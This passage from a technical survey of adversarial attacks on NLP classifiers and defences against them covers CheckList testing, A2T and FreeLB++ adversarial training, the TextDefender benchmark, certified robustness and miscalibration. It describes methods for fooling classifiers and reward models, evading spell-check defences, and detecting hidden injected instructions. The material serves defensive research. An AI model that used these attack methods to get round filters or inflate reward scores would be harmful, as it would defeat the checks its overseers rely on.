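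People also test only what they think of. In the CheckList study, participants without help wrote almost no tests of negation or the order of events. A list of capabilities reduces this problem but omits whatever its writer overlooked, as the Microsoft team's additions showed. Such tests can therefore reveal weaknesses but can't rule them out. For example, all three commercial systems gave neutral answers to sentences like "I am a black woman", but Ribeiro and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that the systems are fair.

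Template sentences are stilted and resemble one another. The 76.4% failure rate is a poor guide to how often Google's system misread real customers, who seldom write only "I didn't love the food". The rate also depends on the words chosen for the template, and a thousand sentences from one template are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones. CheckList partly addresses these problems by running its invariance and directional tests on real tweets, and contrast sets stay close to real test texts. Simple sentences are still useful because failures on them are hard to excuse.

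Specialised versions of CheckList address some gaps. HateCheck tests hate-speech detectors, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends these tests to less-resourced languages of Southeast Asia. M2C covers linguistic features in 12 languages of different types.

Language models can now write many of the tests. In *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), a language model generates a large set of texts, starting from words sampled at random from existing datasets to make the texts more diverse. The system then picks out a difficult subset, and people decide what counts as a failure, turn the failures they find into explicit patterns and check those patterns.

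That judgement is hard to automate. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) asked ten models to edit a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer the edited question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 0.31 and GPT-5.2 0.13, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.21. If the edited question has five options, a score of 0.13 means the model chose "none of the above" only about 30% of the time. The rest of the time, either the edit failed or the model answered its own question wrongly, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. A tester could not trust contrast sets written and labelled by such a model.

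### Results on newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 still miss some edits. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) subtly changed the conditions of 158 school-level problems. The scores of the best models tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, often fell by more than 60%. The models might have treated the changes as typing errors, but a "Forced Correct" prompt meant to prevent this helped only somewhat and generally lowered scores on the original problems.

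*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine newer models on riddles rewritten so that they no longer contained a trick. The models looked for a trick in 82.7% of trials with genuine riddles and in 49.7% of trials with the rewritten ones. The genuine riddles were probably in the training data, and well-known school problems may be too, so edits to unfamiliar texts might cause smaller drops in performance.

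Newer models can also give consistent answers that are wrong. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) found no evidence that rewording logic questions changed how the models behaved, although none of them was very good at answering. It compares individual answers rather than accuracy scores, because two sets of answers can each be 50% correct without agreeing on a single question. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the models that agreed most with their own earlier outputs also repeated more of the medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Evaluations that report invariance should therefore also report accuracy.

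*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) applies behavioural testing to claims in developers' published safety reports. Its framework, LEST, turns a claim, such as that a model refuses harmful requests, into prompts, then varies the prompts to see whether the claim still holds. This works only for claims about visible behaviour, since prompting a model can't verify statements about its training procedures or internal safeguards.

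## Training a model on attacked texts

In training on attacked texts, each altered text keeps its original label, and the model should learn to answer the original and altered versions the same way. When an attack produces the altered texts, this is called discrete adversarial training, because the attack changes whole words or characters. Counterfactual edits instead change the correct label, and a model trained on them should learn to change its answer too.

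### Adding texts once, regenerating them, or shifting word vectors

In the simplest method, a developer trains a model, attacks it, adds the successful alterations to the training data once under their original labels, and trains again. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) did this with a random 20% of the training texts, and reports that the models became more accurate and harder to attack in almost all cases. Altered texts can also come from plain augmentation, in which a program makes changes such as random synonym swaps without calling the model.

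Attacked texts generated only once exploit the weaknesses of the original model, and the retrained model may have different ones. The developer can therefore generate new texts by attacking the current model during training, either every few epochs (passes through the training data) or at every training step.

Another method changes the vectors that represent the words rather than the words themselves. Goyal and colleagues describe adding a small vector r, of length at most ε, to the input during training, in the direction that most increases the model's error. The gradient gives that direction with little computation and no search. But the shifted vectors usually don't correspond to actual words, so nobody can read the result and check its label.

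### Why a search makes training slow

Training against an attacker has a standard objective:

min_θ E_(x, y) [ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, E for the average over training texts x with labels y, S(x) for the search space, and L for the loss, a measure of the model's error. The inner part finds the permitted alteration with the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

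For images, a few gradient steps approximate the inner maximum well because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. A gradient step from the vector for "film" usually produces a vector that matches no word, so a text attack has to try actual substitutes. TextFooler's search needed about 77 model calls for a short film review. Training on one text takes roughly as much computation as three calls, so attacking every review would take about 25 times as much computation as training on it, even without counting the sentence encoder. The search may also miss the worst alteration, in which case the model trains against a weaker attacker than the one in the formula.

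*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by using gradients to choose synonyms. It also found that adversarial training on text worked less well with extra training penalties that had recently helped with images.

### The TextAttack experiment

In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues trained a small LSTM on 3,000 sentences from SST-2. TextAttack first trained on the original texts for a number of epochs. It then replaced them with attacked versions, which it regenerated periodically against the current model. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

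| Attack in the test | Trained on unaltered texts | On DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | On DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | On TextFooler, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.30 | 76.38 | 73.16 | 61.85 |
| TextFooler | 2.23 | 4.78 | 13.42 | 29.63 |
| DeepWordBug | 23.46 | 35.07 | 44.74 | 40.09 |
| BAE | 25.51 | 27.63 | 32.77 | 39.36 |
| HotFlip | 64.57 | 65.06 | 66.87 | 55.75 |
| Pruthi | 59.01 | 57.08 | 58.28 | 52.60 |

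Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63%, but clean accuracy fell by more than 15 points, to 61.85%. Replacing the original texts with attacked ones probably contributed to this fall. Because the task has two labels, 61.85% is only about 12 points better than guessing.

Some of the robustness carried over to other attacks. Training on DeepWordBug's character edits for 75 epochs raised accuracy under TextFooler, which replaces words, from 2.23% to 13.42%. Training on TextFooler's word replacements for 20 epochs helped more against DeepWordBug than training on DeepWordBug's own edits for 20 epochs.

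The model trained on TextFooler gave more wrong answers under HotFlip and under Pruthi, an attack that makes typing errors. Yet HotFlip's success rate fell from 16.5% to 9.9%, and Pruthi's from 23.7% to 15.0%. These rates count only texts that the model got right before the attack, and this model got fewer right to begin with. Comparing models by success rate alone would therefore favor the one that is less accurate under both attacks.

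### How A2T works

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed an attack that is cheap enough to repeat during training. They call the whole procedure A2T, for "Attacking to Training". In their experiments it ran as follows:

1. Train the model for one epoch on the original texts.
2. Shuffle the training set and attack the texts one by one. Skip the failures, and stop when the successful alterations amount to 20% of the training set or no texts remain.
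3. Train for one epoch on all the original texts together with the alterations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, attacking the current model each time.

The loss has one term for the original texts and one for the alterations:

L(θ, x, y) + α L(θ, x_adv, y),

where x_adv is the altered text and α sets its weight. Yoo and Qi set α to 1. Since the original texts stay in the training data, the model keeps practising on ordinary inputs.

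The attack is a modified TextFooler. It ranks words by gradient instead of by deletion, which saves hundreds of model calls on a long review. The importance of word i is

I(x_i) = ‖∇_{e_i} L(θ, x, y)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute values of the gradient with respect to the word's vector e_i. A2T also stores each word's nearest neighbours in advance.

A2T checks sentence meaning with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, instead of the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can take up 9 GB of a graphics card's memory. DistilBERT needs about a tenth as much. A2T's constraints are also stricter than TextFooler's. TextAttack's *A2T* recipe requires each substitute to be among the original word's 20 nearest neighbours, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The whole text must keep a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, and the attack may change at most 10% of the words in a long text.

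Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler, 8,760 with TextFooler and gradient ranking, and 5,988 with A2T. A2T is almost three times as fast as TextFooler per attempt, but its stricter constraints make it fail more often. Yoo and Qi report success rates of 42.9% for A2T and 85.0% for TextFooler against an ordinary BERT model, so each usable training text takes about 14 seconds with A2T and 20 with TextFooler. Successful attacks also become rarer as training makes the model more robust. After training, A2T succeeded on only 12.7% of test reviews. At that rate, it would run out of training reviews before reaching the 20% target.

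### What A2T changed

Yoo and Qi attacked 1,000 test texts from each of four datasets. These are the attack success rates against BERT in per cent, after ordinary training and then after A2T:

| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
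| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

On IMDB, the gains extended to attacks that take their substitutes from other sources, such as PWWS, which uses WordNet, and PSO, which uses HowNet. On short film reviews and SNLI, most of the other attacks succeeded almost as often as before. TextFooler still fooled the trained model on two thirds of IMDB reviews and more than 90% of short film reviews.

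A model trained on attacked texts can do well on a fixed test set and still be vulnerable to a fresh attack. Yoo and Qi also gave the trained model IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT, and it labelled 94% of them correctly. When they ran TextFooler against the trained model directly, the attack succeeded 66% of the time. Training had removed most of the weaknesses that the stored texts exploited, but a new search found others.

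Yoo and Qi also tested A2T-MLM, a variant that takes its substitutes from a masked language model. The next table compares BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts, both from the dataset it was trained on and from another one:

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | A2T | A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IMDB | 94.0 | 94.5 | 93.1 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 92.1 | 92.5 | 90.7 |
| Short film reviews | Short film reviews | 85.4 | 85.6 | 83.8 |
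| Short film reviews | Yelp | 90.6 | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.3 | 96.7 | 95.9 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.3 | 89.2 | 85.0 |
| SNLI | SNLI | 90.3 | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 73.3 | 73.8 | 70.9 |

A2T barely lowered accuracy on the training dataset and raised it slightly on three of the four others. A2T-MLM lowered accuracy in every case. Yoo and Qi suspect that its substitutes often change a text's meaning, so that the model trains on texts with wrong labels.

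Yoo and Qi trained models on IMDB reviews and varied the share of reviews that were attacked, from none to all. The model trained with 20% of the reviews attacked was the most robust.

### When plain augmentation is enough

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, compared attacked texts with random ones from the same search space. Their own attack, BFF, can return to an earlier text when a series of replacements leads nowhere. They measured accuracy under attack by running both BFF and TextFooler on every text, with up to 2,000 model calls each, and counted a text as correct only if both attacks failed. The last column gives training time on IMDB as a multiple of ordinary training:

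| Added to the training data | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1 |
| 8 random alterations per text | 83.3 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 8.0 |
| TextFooler, once | 83.5 | 49.0 | 61.5 | 56.1 |
| BFF, once | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 |
| TextFooler, at every step | 84.0 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 58.0 |
| BFF, at every step | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 270.7 |

On IMDB, training on eight random alterations of each review worked better than using either attack once, and training took about a seventh of the time. Eight random versions cover more of the search space than one attacked version, which exposes only a single weak point. Attacking once is hard to justify on long texts, because attacking at every step gave much better results and, with TextFooler, took hardly more time.

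The size of the search space explains much of the difference between datasets. An SST-2 text has on average about 28 permitted versions, and a few random samples cover a good part of them. Plain augmentation is a sensible choice for such short texts, since the method that needs the most computation added only two more points. An IMDB review has about 10^64 versions. Random samples still help, but BFF at every step added another 18 points. The extra training time may be worth it if an attacker can search long texts for many rounds.

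None of these methods lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.8 points. Ivgi and Berant used pretrained models, kept the original texts in training, and used larger training sets and stricter constraints than the TextAttack experiment, so it's unclear which of these differences prevented a larger drop.

Morris and colleagues found that augmentation raised a small convolutional network's accuracy on unattacked texts, mostly when there were very few training texts. That is a good reason to use augmentation, but the gain isn't evidence of robustness.

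Random samples have an advantage in this comparison because they follow the same rules as the test attacks. A developer who trains on random synonyms will probably gain less against typing errors. Augmentation unrelated to the attack can still help somewhat. Yoo and Qi translated IMDB reviews into German and back for training, which reduced A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%. On short film reviews, the rate fell only from 20.9% to 19.2%.

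### Altered texts written by language models

Language models can now write the altered training texts, and recent work uses them mostly for plain augmentation. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trains a detector to find instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. A language model rewrites each hidden instruction three times in each of seven styles. The system generates all of these versions before training and reuses them, so it can't tailor them to the detector's remaining weaknesses.

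Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared paraphrases with several kinds of attacked text. They trained models that score texts instead of labelling them, including reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. For most of their attacks on reward models, success means that an altered bad answer scores higher than a good one. For inserted sentences, it means that an unrelated sentence raises the score of a good answer. These are the success rates in per cent:

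| Training | Simple errors | HotFlip | Masked-language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Paraphrases by Gemma 3 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| Simple errors | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Combination | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Training on the paraphrases hardly changed the attacks' success rates, although the attacks needed about 30% more steps. Training on simple typing and word-order errors, which take almost no effort to make, helped far more. The paraphrases had not been selected for fooling the model, so the result is evidence against training on plain paraphrases, but not against every use of a language model as an attacker.

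Training on a combination of simple errors, HotFlip swaps, shifted word vectors and inserted sentences worked best overall, because robustness to one attack often failed to carry over to others. For rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, training on inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 21.1% to 0.2%, while HotFlip's rose from 97.9% to 100%. Training on the combination changed the models' average performance on their ordinary tasks by less than one point.

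### How to check a claimed gain

Training on attacked texts may improve accuracy only against the attack used in training, so testing against that attack alone can be misleading. When Ivgi and Berant added TextFooler's texts to the IMDB training data once, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 70.2% to 77.5%, but accuracy under a search that tries random alterations fell from 73.1% to 67.7%.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, trained and tested models on the same kind of attack, distracting sentences from a collection called AddSent. Their larger model's score rose from 68.9% to 88.4%. The 1,779 training examples are almost exactly half of the 3,560 questions in their error analysis, so the training data may have included near-copies of test questions. Either way, the result is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. *Towards Fine-grained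 and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) has a better design, because it trains a detector of machine-written text on paraphrases from the program DIPPER and tests it on rewrites by GPT-5.1, which it never uses in training.

Training on attacked texts can also raise measured robustness through wrong labels. Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler, with its original constraints, had changed "compelling" to "unconvincing" in a favourable film review. A model trained on that text with its original label learns to classify an unconvincing film as good. The same attack then fails more often, so the model looks more robust. Lower accuracy on unaltered texts and in other domains, as with A2T-MLM, is a reason to suspect this.

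The remedy is to have people label a sample of the altered texts. Ivgi and Berant tightened their constraints and asked 25 graduate students to label original and attacked texts. The students' accuracy fell from 98.0% to 96.0% on IMDB and from 89.0% to 83.5% on BoolQ, so the attacked BoolQ texts still had a small labeling problem. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) uses an automatic filter that keeps a paraphrase only if its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.85, because lower thresholds let in paraphrases that changed the meaning and higher ones removed useful variety.

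The choice of when to stop training can hide the loss of clean accuracy. In the TextAttack experiment, training on DeepWordBug attacks lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points after 20 epochs and 4.1 points after 75, while the gain against DeepWordBug grew from 11.6 to 21.3 points. A developer who stops when clean accuracy is highest will report a small loss but give up much of the robustness. Reporting clean accuracy from one epoch and robustness from another would be misleading.

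Morris and colleagues used early stopping for the baseline model, which was trained on unaltered texts, but trained the others for a fixed number of epochs. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from overtraining on only 3,000 sentences. Training a model on the unaltered texts for the same 20 or 75 epochs would have separated the effect of overtraining from the effect of the attacked texts.

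## Comparing defences under the same attack

How much a defence seems to help depends on the attack used to test it. Li and colleagues rebuilt ten published defences, added one of their own, and ran the same attacks against all eleven. Later papers call their benchmark TextDefender, after the name of its code.

Earlier defence papers each set their own limits on the attacker, such as how many words it could change and how often it could call the model. Most tried very few attacks, so a defence could look strong because nobody had run the attack that would have broken it. Some also built the defence from the same synonym list the attack used.

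### The common limits

Li and colleagues used two datasets, the short news texts of AG News and the long film reviews of IMDB, and applied these limits to every attack:

| | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a text | 44 words | 208 words |
| Minimum sentence similarity | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Substitutes per word, at most | 50 | 50 |
| Words changed, at most | 30% (about 13) | 10% (about 21) |
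| Model calls, at most | 50 per word (about 2,200) | 50 per word (about 10,400) |

The benchmark's limits on substitutes and changed words come from attacking undefended BERT with looser and looser settings. BERT's accuracy hardly fell further beyond 50 substitutes. A defended model might keep losing accuracy beyond that point, but the benchmark would not show it.

The limit on calls rarely affects the attacks in the comparison. On AG News, TextFooler averaged 317 calls per text against undefended BERT and 583 against the defence that required the most calls. The limit handicapped the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, which were left out because they did poorly in preliminary tests and took too long. The remaining attacks, TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, all rank words and replace them greedily.

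### How each kind of defence works

Augmentation adds attacked texts to the training data. A variant called MixADA also trains on blends of two examples.

PGD and FreeLB train on shifted word vectors. PGD builds up the shift δ in several steps:

δ_(t+1) = Π_ε (δ_t + α g / |g|).

Here g is the gradient of the model's error with respect to the shift, and α is the step length. Π_ε shortens the result to length ε if it is longer. PGD trains the model on the final shift, while FreeLB also trains it on the intermediate shifts. TA-VAT and InfoBERT build on the same idea.

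DNE and ASCC replace the limit ε with a region that contains every weighted average of the vectors for a word and its synonyms. During training, both methods search this region for the most damaging point. The region follows the directions of real substitutions, but its shape depends on the list of synonyms.

Random smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. If an attacker changes only a few words, many of the copies no longer contain the damaging combination. SAFER swaps words for random synonyms, and RanMASK hides random words. Li and colleagues used 100 copies per text on AG News and 16 on IMDB.

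Interval bound propagation calculates the range of outputs that a set of substitutions could produce. Suppose a toy classifier represents each word of a two-word text by one number, a and b, and labels the text positive if 2a − b is above zero. Across the original words and their synonyms, a ranges from 0.5 to 0.8 and b from 0.3 to 0.9. The lowest possible result is 2 × 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1, so every combination is labelled positive, and there is no need to try each one. In a real network the range usually widens from layer to layer, so the method often can't certify a text even when no substitution would change its label.

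### What a certificate guarantees

Interval bounds and random smoothing can produce a certificate, which is a guarantee that

f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in S_adv(x).

S_adv(x) is usually the set of all texts an attacker can make from x by replacing words with listed synonyms. No search can find a successful attack inside a certified set. Certificates from random smoothing are slightly weaker, because they are estimated from a sample of randomly altered copies of x and hold only with high probability.

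The guarantee covers only substitutions on the list, so it doesn't extend to a missing synonym, a typing error or an added sentence. The list can also be too broad. If it pairs "funny" with "laughable", the certified model has to give a review the same label whether it calls the film funny or laughable.

Most certified methods need the list because they calculate bounds for particular substitutes. Their certificates therefore cover an attack only if the defender's list includes the attacker's substitutes. Among the certified methods that Li and colleagues review, only RanMASK does not need the list. It hides words at random, so its guarantee depends on how many words the attacker changes and not on what replaces them.

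Certified defences are still mostly a matter of small networks and known lists. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit both how steeply a model's output can change and how quickly that steepness can change. If a substitution shifts the input by δ, each output F satisfies

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j,k T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|,

where M_j is the largest possible slope in direction j and T_jk the largest curvature. Training penalises both. On a Yahoo dataset, the researchers report a certified accuracy of 90.7%, about 23.4% better than an earlier method that limits only the slope. But M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first term is a valid bound by itself and the second can only loosen it. The gain presumably comes from the effect of the penalties on the trained model.

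Bouri and colleagues derive their bounds for LSTMs and convolutional networks, not transformers. They say it is often unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, but their own certificates also cover a fixed set of nearest neighbours.

### Results on AG News and IMDB

The TextDefender results do not include any interval-bound method. For the other defences, all applied to BERT, Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts, which gives a margin of error of up to about 3 points. These are the percentages for AG News:

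| Defence | Kind | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| Augmentation | Attacked texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| MixADA | Attacked texts | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 |
| PGD | Shifted vectors | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| FreeLB | Shifted vectors | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| TA-VAT | Shifted vectors | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
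| InfoBERT | Shifted vectors | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 |
| DNE | Synonym region | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 |
| ASCC | Synonym region | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 |
| SAFER | Random smoothing | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 |
| RanMASK | Random smoothing | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 |
| FreeLB++ | Shifted vectors | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |

Most models did worse on the longer IMDB reviews:

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
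|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
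| RanMASK | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB, has the highest accuracy in five of the six attack columns. Under TextFooler on AG News, it is 13 points ahead of the second-best defence, plain augmentation, which requires the developer to know the attack in advance. The exception is BERT-Attack on AG News, where six other defences score higher, including the original FreeLB. Under BERT-Attack on IMDB, FreeLB++ leads SAFER by only 1.4 points, which could be chance.

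### Why FreeLB++ did best

FreeLB normally limits the length of the shift to an ε of about 0.01, which may be too small to reach the vector of any real substitute. FreeLB++ removes the limit and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. A shift can't be longer than the number of steps times α, so the number of steps now determines how far the search can go.

Li and colleagues tested the limit separately for PGD and FreeLB. These are the accuracies under TextFooler on AG News:

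| Limit ε | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8 | 30.5 |
| 0.1 | 43.6 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| None | 45.2 | 45.8 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.5% throughout. Accuracy under attack also rose with the number of steps, up to about 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD, then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that very large shifts produce training examples too unlike the original texts.

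Loosening one limit more than doubled PGD's accuracy under TextFooler, so the 24.8% in the main table, obtained with the original paper's settings, is far below the best PGD can do. The table therefore compares settings as much as methods. Under BERT-Attack, the looser limit raised PGD's accuracy from 31.5% to 45.3% but barely changed FreeLB's, which went from 43.6% to 42.5%.

### How the rules affect the ranking

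SAFER, DNE and ASCC need a list of synonyms. Li and colleagues built the defenders' list from ordinary word vectors and the attackers' list from counter-fitted ones. When they gave the defenders the attackers' list instead, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose considerably:

| Defence | Separate lists | Shared list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 |

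This helps to explain why published claims conflict. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) introduced DNE and reports that it consistently beat all existing defences on IMDB, AG News and SNLI. According to Li and colleagues, that work used the attacker's synonyms in training. Separate lists are the more realistic test, since a defender can't choose an attacker's vocabulary. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers had 73% of the same synonyms.

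Accuracy under attack depends even more on how a smoothing defence combines its predictions for the altered copies of a text. It can average the raw scores, as in the main tables, or take a majority vote among the predicted labels. On AG News, switching from averaging to voting raised SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6% without changing its clean accuracy. The same switch raised accuracy from 21.5% to 68.6% for a version of RanMASK that hides only 5% of the words.

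Most of that gain probably comes from hiding information. If all 100 copies of a news text vote "sports", the attacker receives a confidence of 100%. A replacement may make every copy less certain, but the confidence TextFooler uses to choose replacements stays at 100% until some votes change. Li and colleagues recommend averaging when testing a defence, because they knew of no effective attack on voting. Label-only attacks are a better choice for testing a voting defence.

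The limit on changed words also favours random smoothing, which works best when the attacker leaves most of the text unchanged. Raising the limit for all models would show which defences depend on it.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

TextDefender runs each attack unchanged against every defence. A real attacker may know about the defence and look for a way around it.

*Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* (2021) tested spelling correction against attackers who knew about the corrector and could make up to four changes in texts of about 40 words. Correction barely reduced the attackers' success rate, because they only had to find misspellings that the corrector missed or repaired wrongly.

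Defence papers still leave such attackers out. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tests its method for detecting attacked texts against TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and the tightened TextFooler of Morris and colleagues, all from TextAttack. It omits character edits on the grounds that spell-checkers often filter them easily, but this is much less true when the attacker knows about the spell-checker.

A defence can work even when the attacker knows about it. In *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) classify several random parts of a text and combine the answers. They tested this with three classifiers, four attacks and three datasets. When the attacker knew the strategy, the attack success rate was at most 10% with one exception, and often below 5%. The method relies on attacks changing as little of the text as possible, so an attacker willing to change more might do better.

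### False robustness from distorted confidence

A model's scores can also be unhelpful to an attacker without anyone intending it. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) examines models whose confidence is almost always very high, or almost always very low. Such models are badly calibrated, meaning their confidence doesn't match how often they are right. They can look robust even though adversarial examples against them still exist.

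A classifier turns its raw scores l_1 to l_C into a confidence for each label c:

p_c = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_i exp(l_i / T).

The temperature T is normally 1. A lower temperature pushes the highest confidence towards 100% and a higher one spreads confidence more evenly, but neither changes which label has the highest confidence.

Suppose a film review has raw scores of 4 for "positive" and 1 for "negative", and a replacement changes them to 3.2 and 1.2. At a temperature of 1, confidence in "positive" falls from 95% to 88%, so the attack keeps the replacement. At a temperature of 0.1, confidence before and after the replacement is so close to 100% that single-precision arithmetic rounds both values to exactly 1, so the attack detects no drop.

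Raina and colleagues measured the effect on DeBERTa with short film reviews and TextAttack's default attacks. The last four columns give accuracy under attack before and after they corrected the temperature:

| Model | Average confidence | TextFooler | Corrected | DeepWordBug | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.08 | 17.8 | – | 20.1 | – |
| Same model, lower temperature | 99.98 | 54.4 | 17.8 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
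| DDi-AT | 99.97 | 56.5 | 18.4 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| PGD, rescaled gradients | 99.96 | 58.0 | 17.7 | 67.0 | 25.7 |
| ASCC, rescaled gradients | 99.97 | 54.3 | 15.1 | 67.4 | 26.8 |

The second model gives exactly the same labels as the first, so none of its extra 37 points under TextFooler can be real robustness. DDi-AT, a training method that had shown promise on images, rescales every gradient to the same length, and Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to that step. Adding the step to PGD and ASCC had the same effect.

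Their check takes three steps:

1. Use labelled validation texts to find the temperature that minimises the average of −log p for the correct label.
2. Attack the model at that temperature.
3. Give the resulting texts to the original model and count its errors.

Because the temperature never changes the predicted label, a text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original.

The check worked less well on a model with low confidence in almost all its predictions. The model's accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.2% before the correction and 31.5% after. Raina and colleagues then searched for the temperature at which the attack reduced accuracy most, and accuracy fell to 22.0%. This search is slower because the tester has to attack the validation texts at many temperatures.

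Training at high temperature, by contrast, produced useful gains that remained after the check, though they were much smaller than the false ones. A training temperature of 200 raised corrected accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while lowering clean accuracy by about one point.

TextDefender predates the check. Models trained with PGD without rescaled gradients had an average confidence of 97.56%, close to that of ordinarily trained models, so the PGD result in TextDefender is probably not an illusion of this kind. FreeLB++ trains on much larger shifts, and its lead still has to be checked the same way.

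### Defences from 2025

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, criticise TextDefender for covering only two datasets, only text classification and only defences from before 2021. Their benchmark has six datasets, including tests of common sense, and uses whole test sets instead of samples. It leaves out defences that need a synonym list. It runs TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings, without TextDefender's shared limits. On SST-2, undefended BERT kept 6.6% accuracy under TextFooler, and PGD raised this to only 8.7%.

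Wang and Lin report that training at a high temperature consistently worked best, along with their own variant of it. The variant sets the temperature to

T = T_base + α H(p),

where H(p) measures how uncertain the prediction is. They explain that uncertain predictions should get a lower temperature, but with their α of 0.5, the formula gives them a higher one. Their description of the experiments also doesn't mention correcting the temperature before the attack, as Raina and colleagues did when they tested high-temperature training. Some of the measured advantage may therefore be false.

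Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, propose a defence called PuRe that changes how the model represents a text. It takes the vectors of all the words in a text, finds the direction v in which they vary most, and removes that direction:

X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ,

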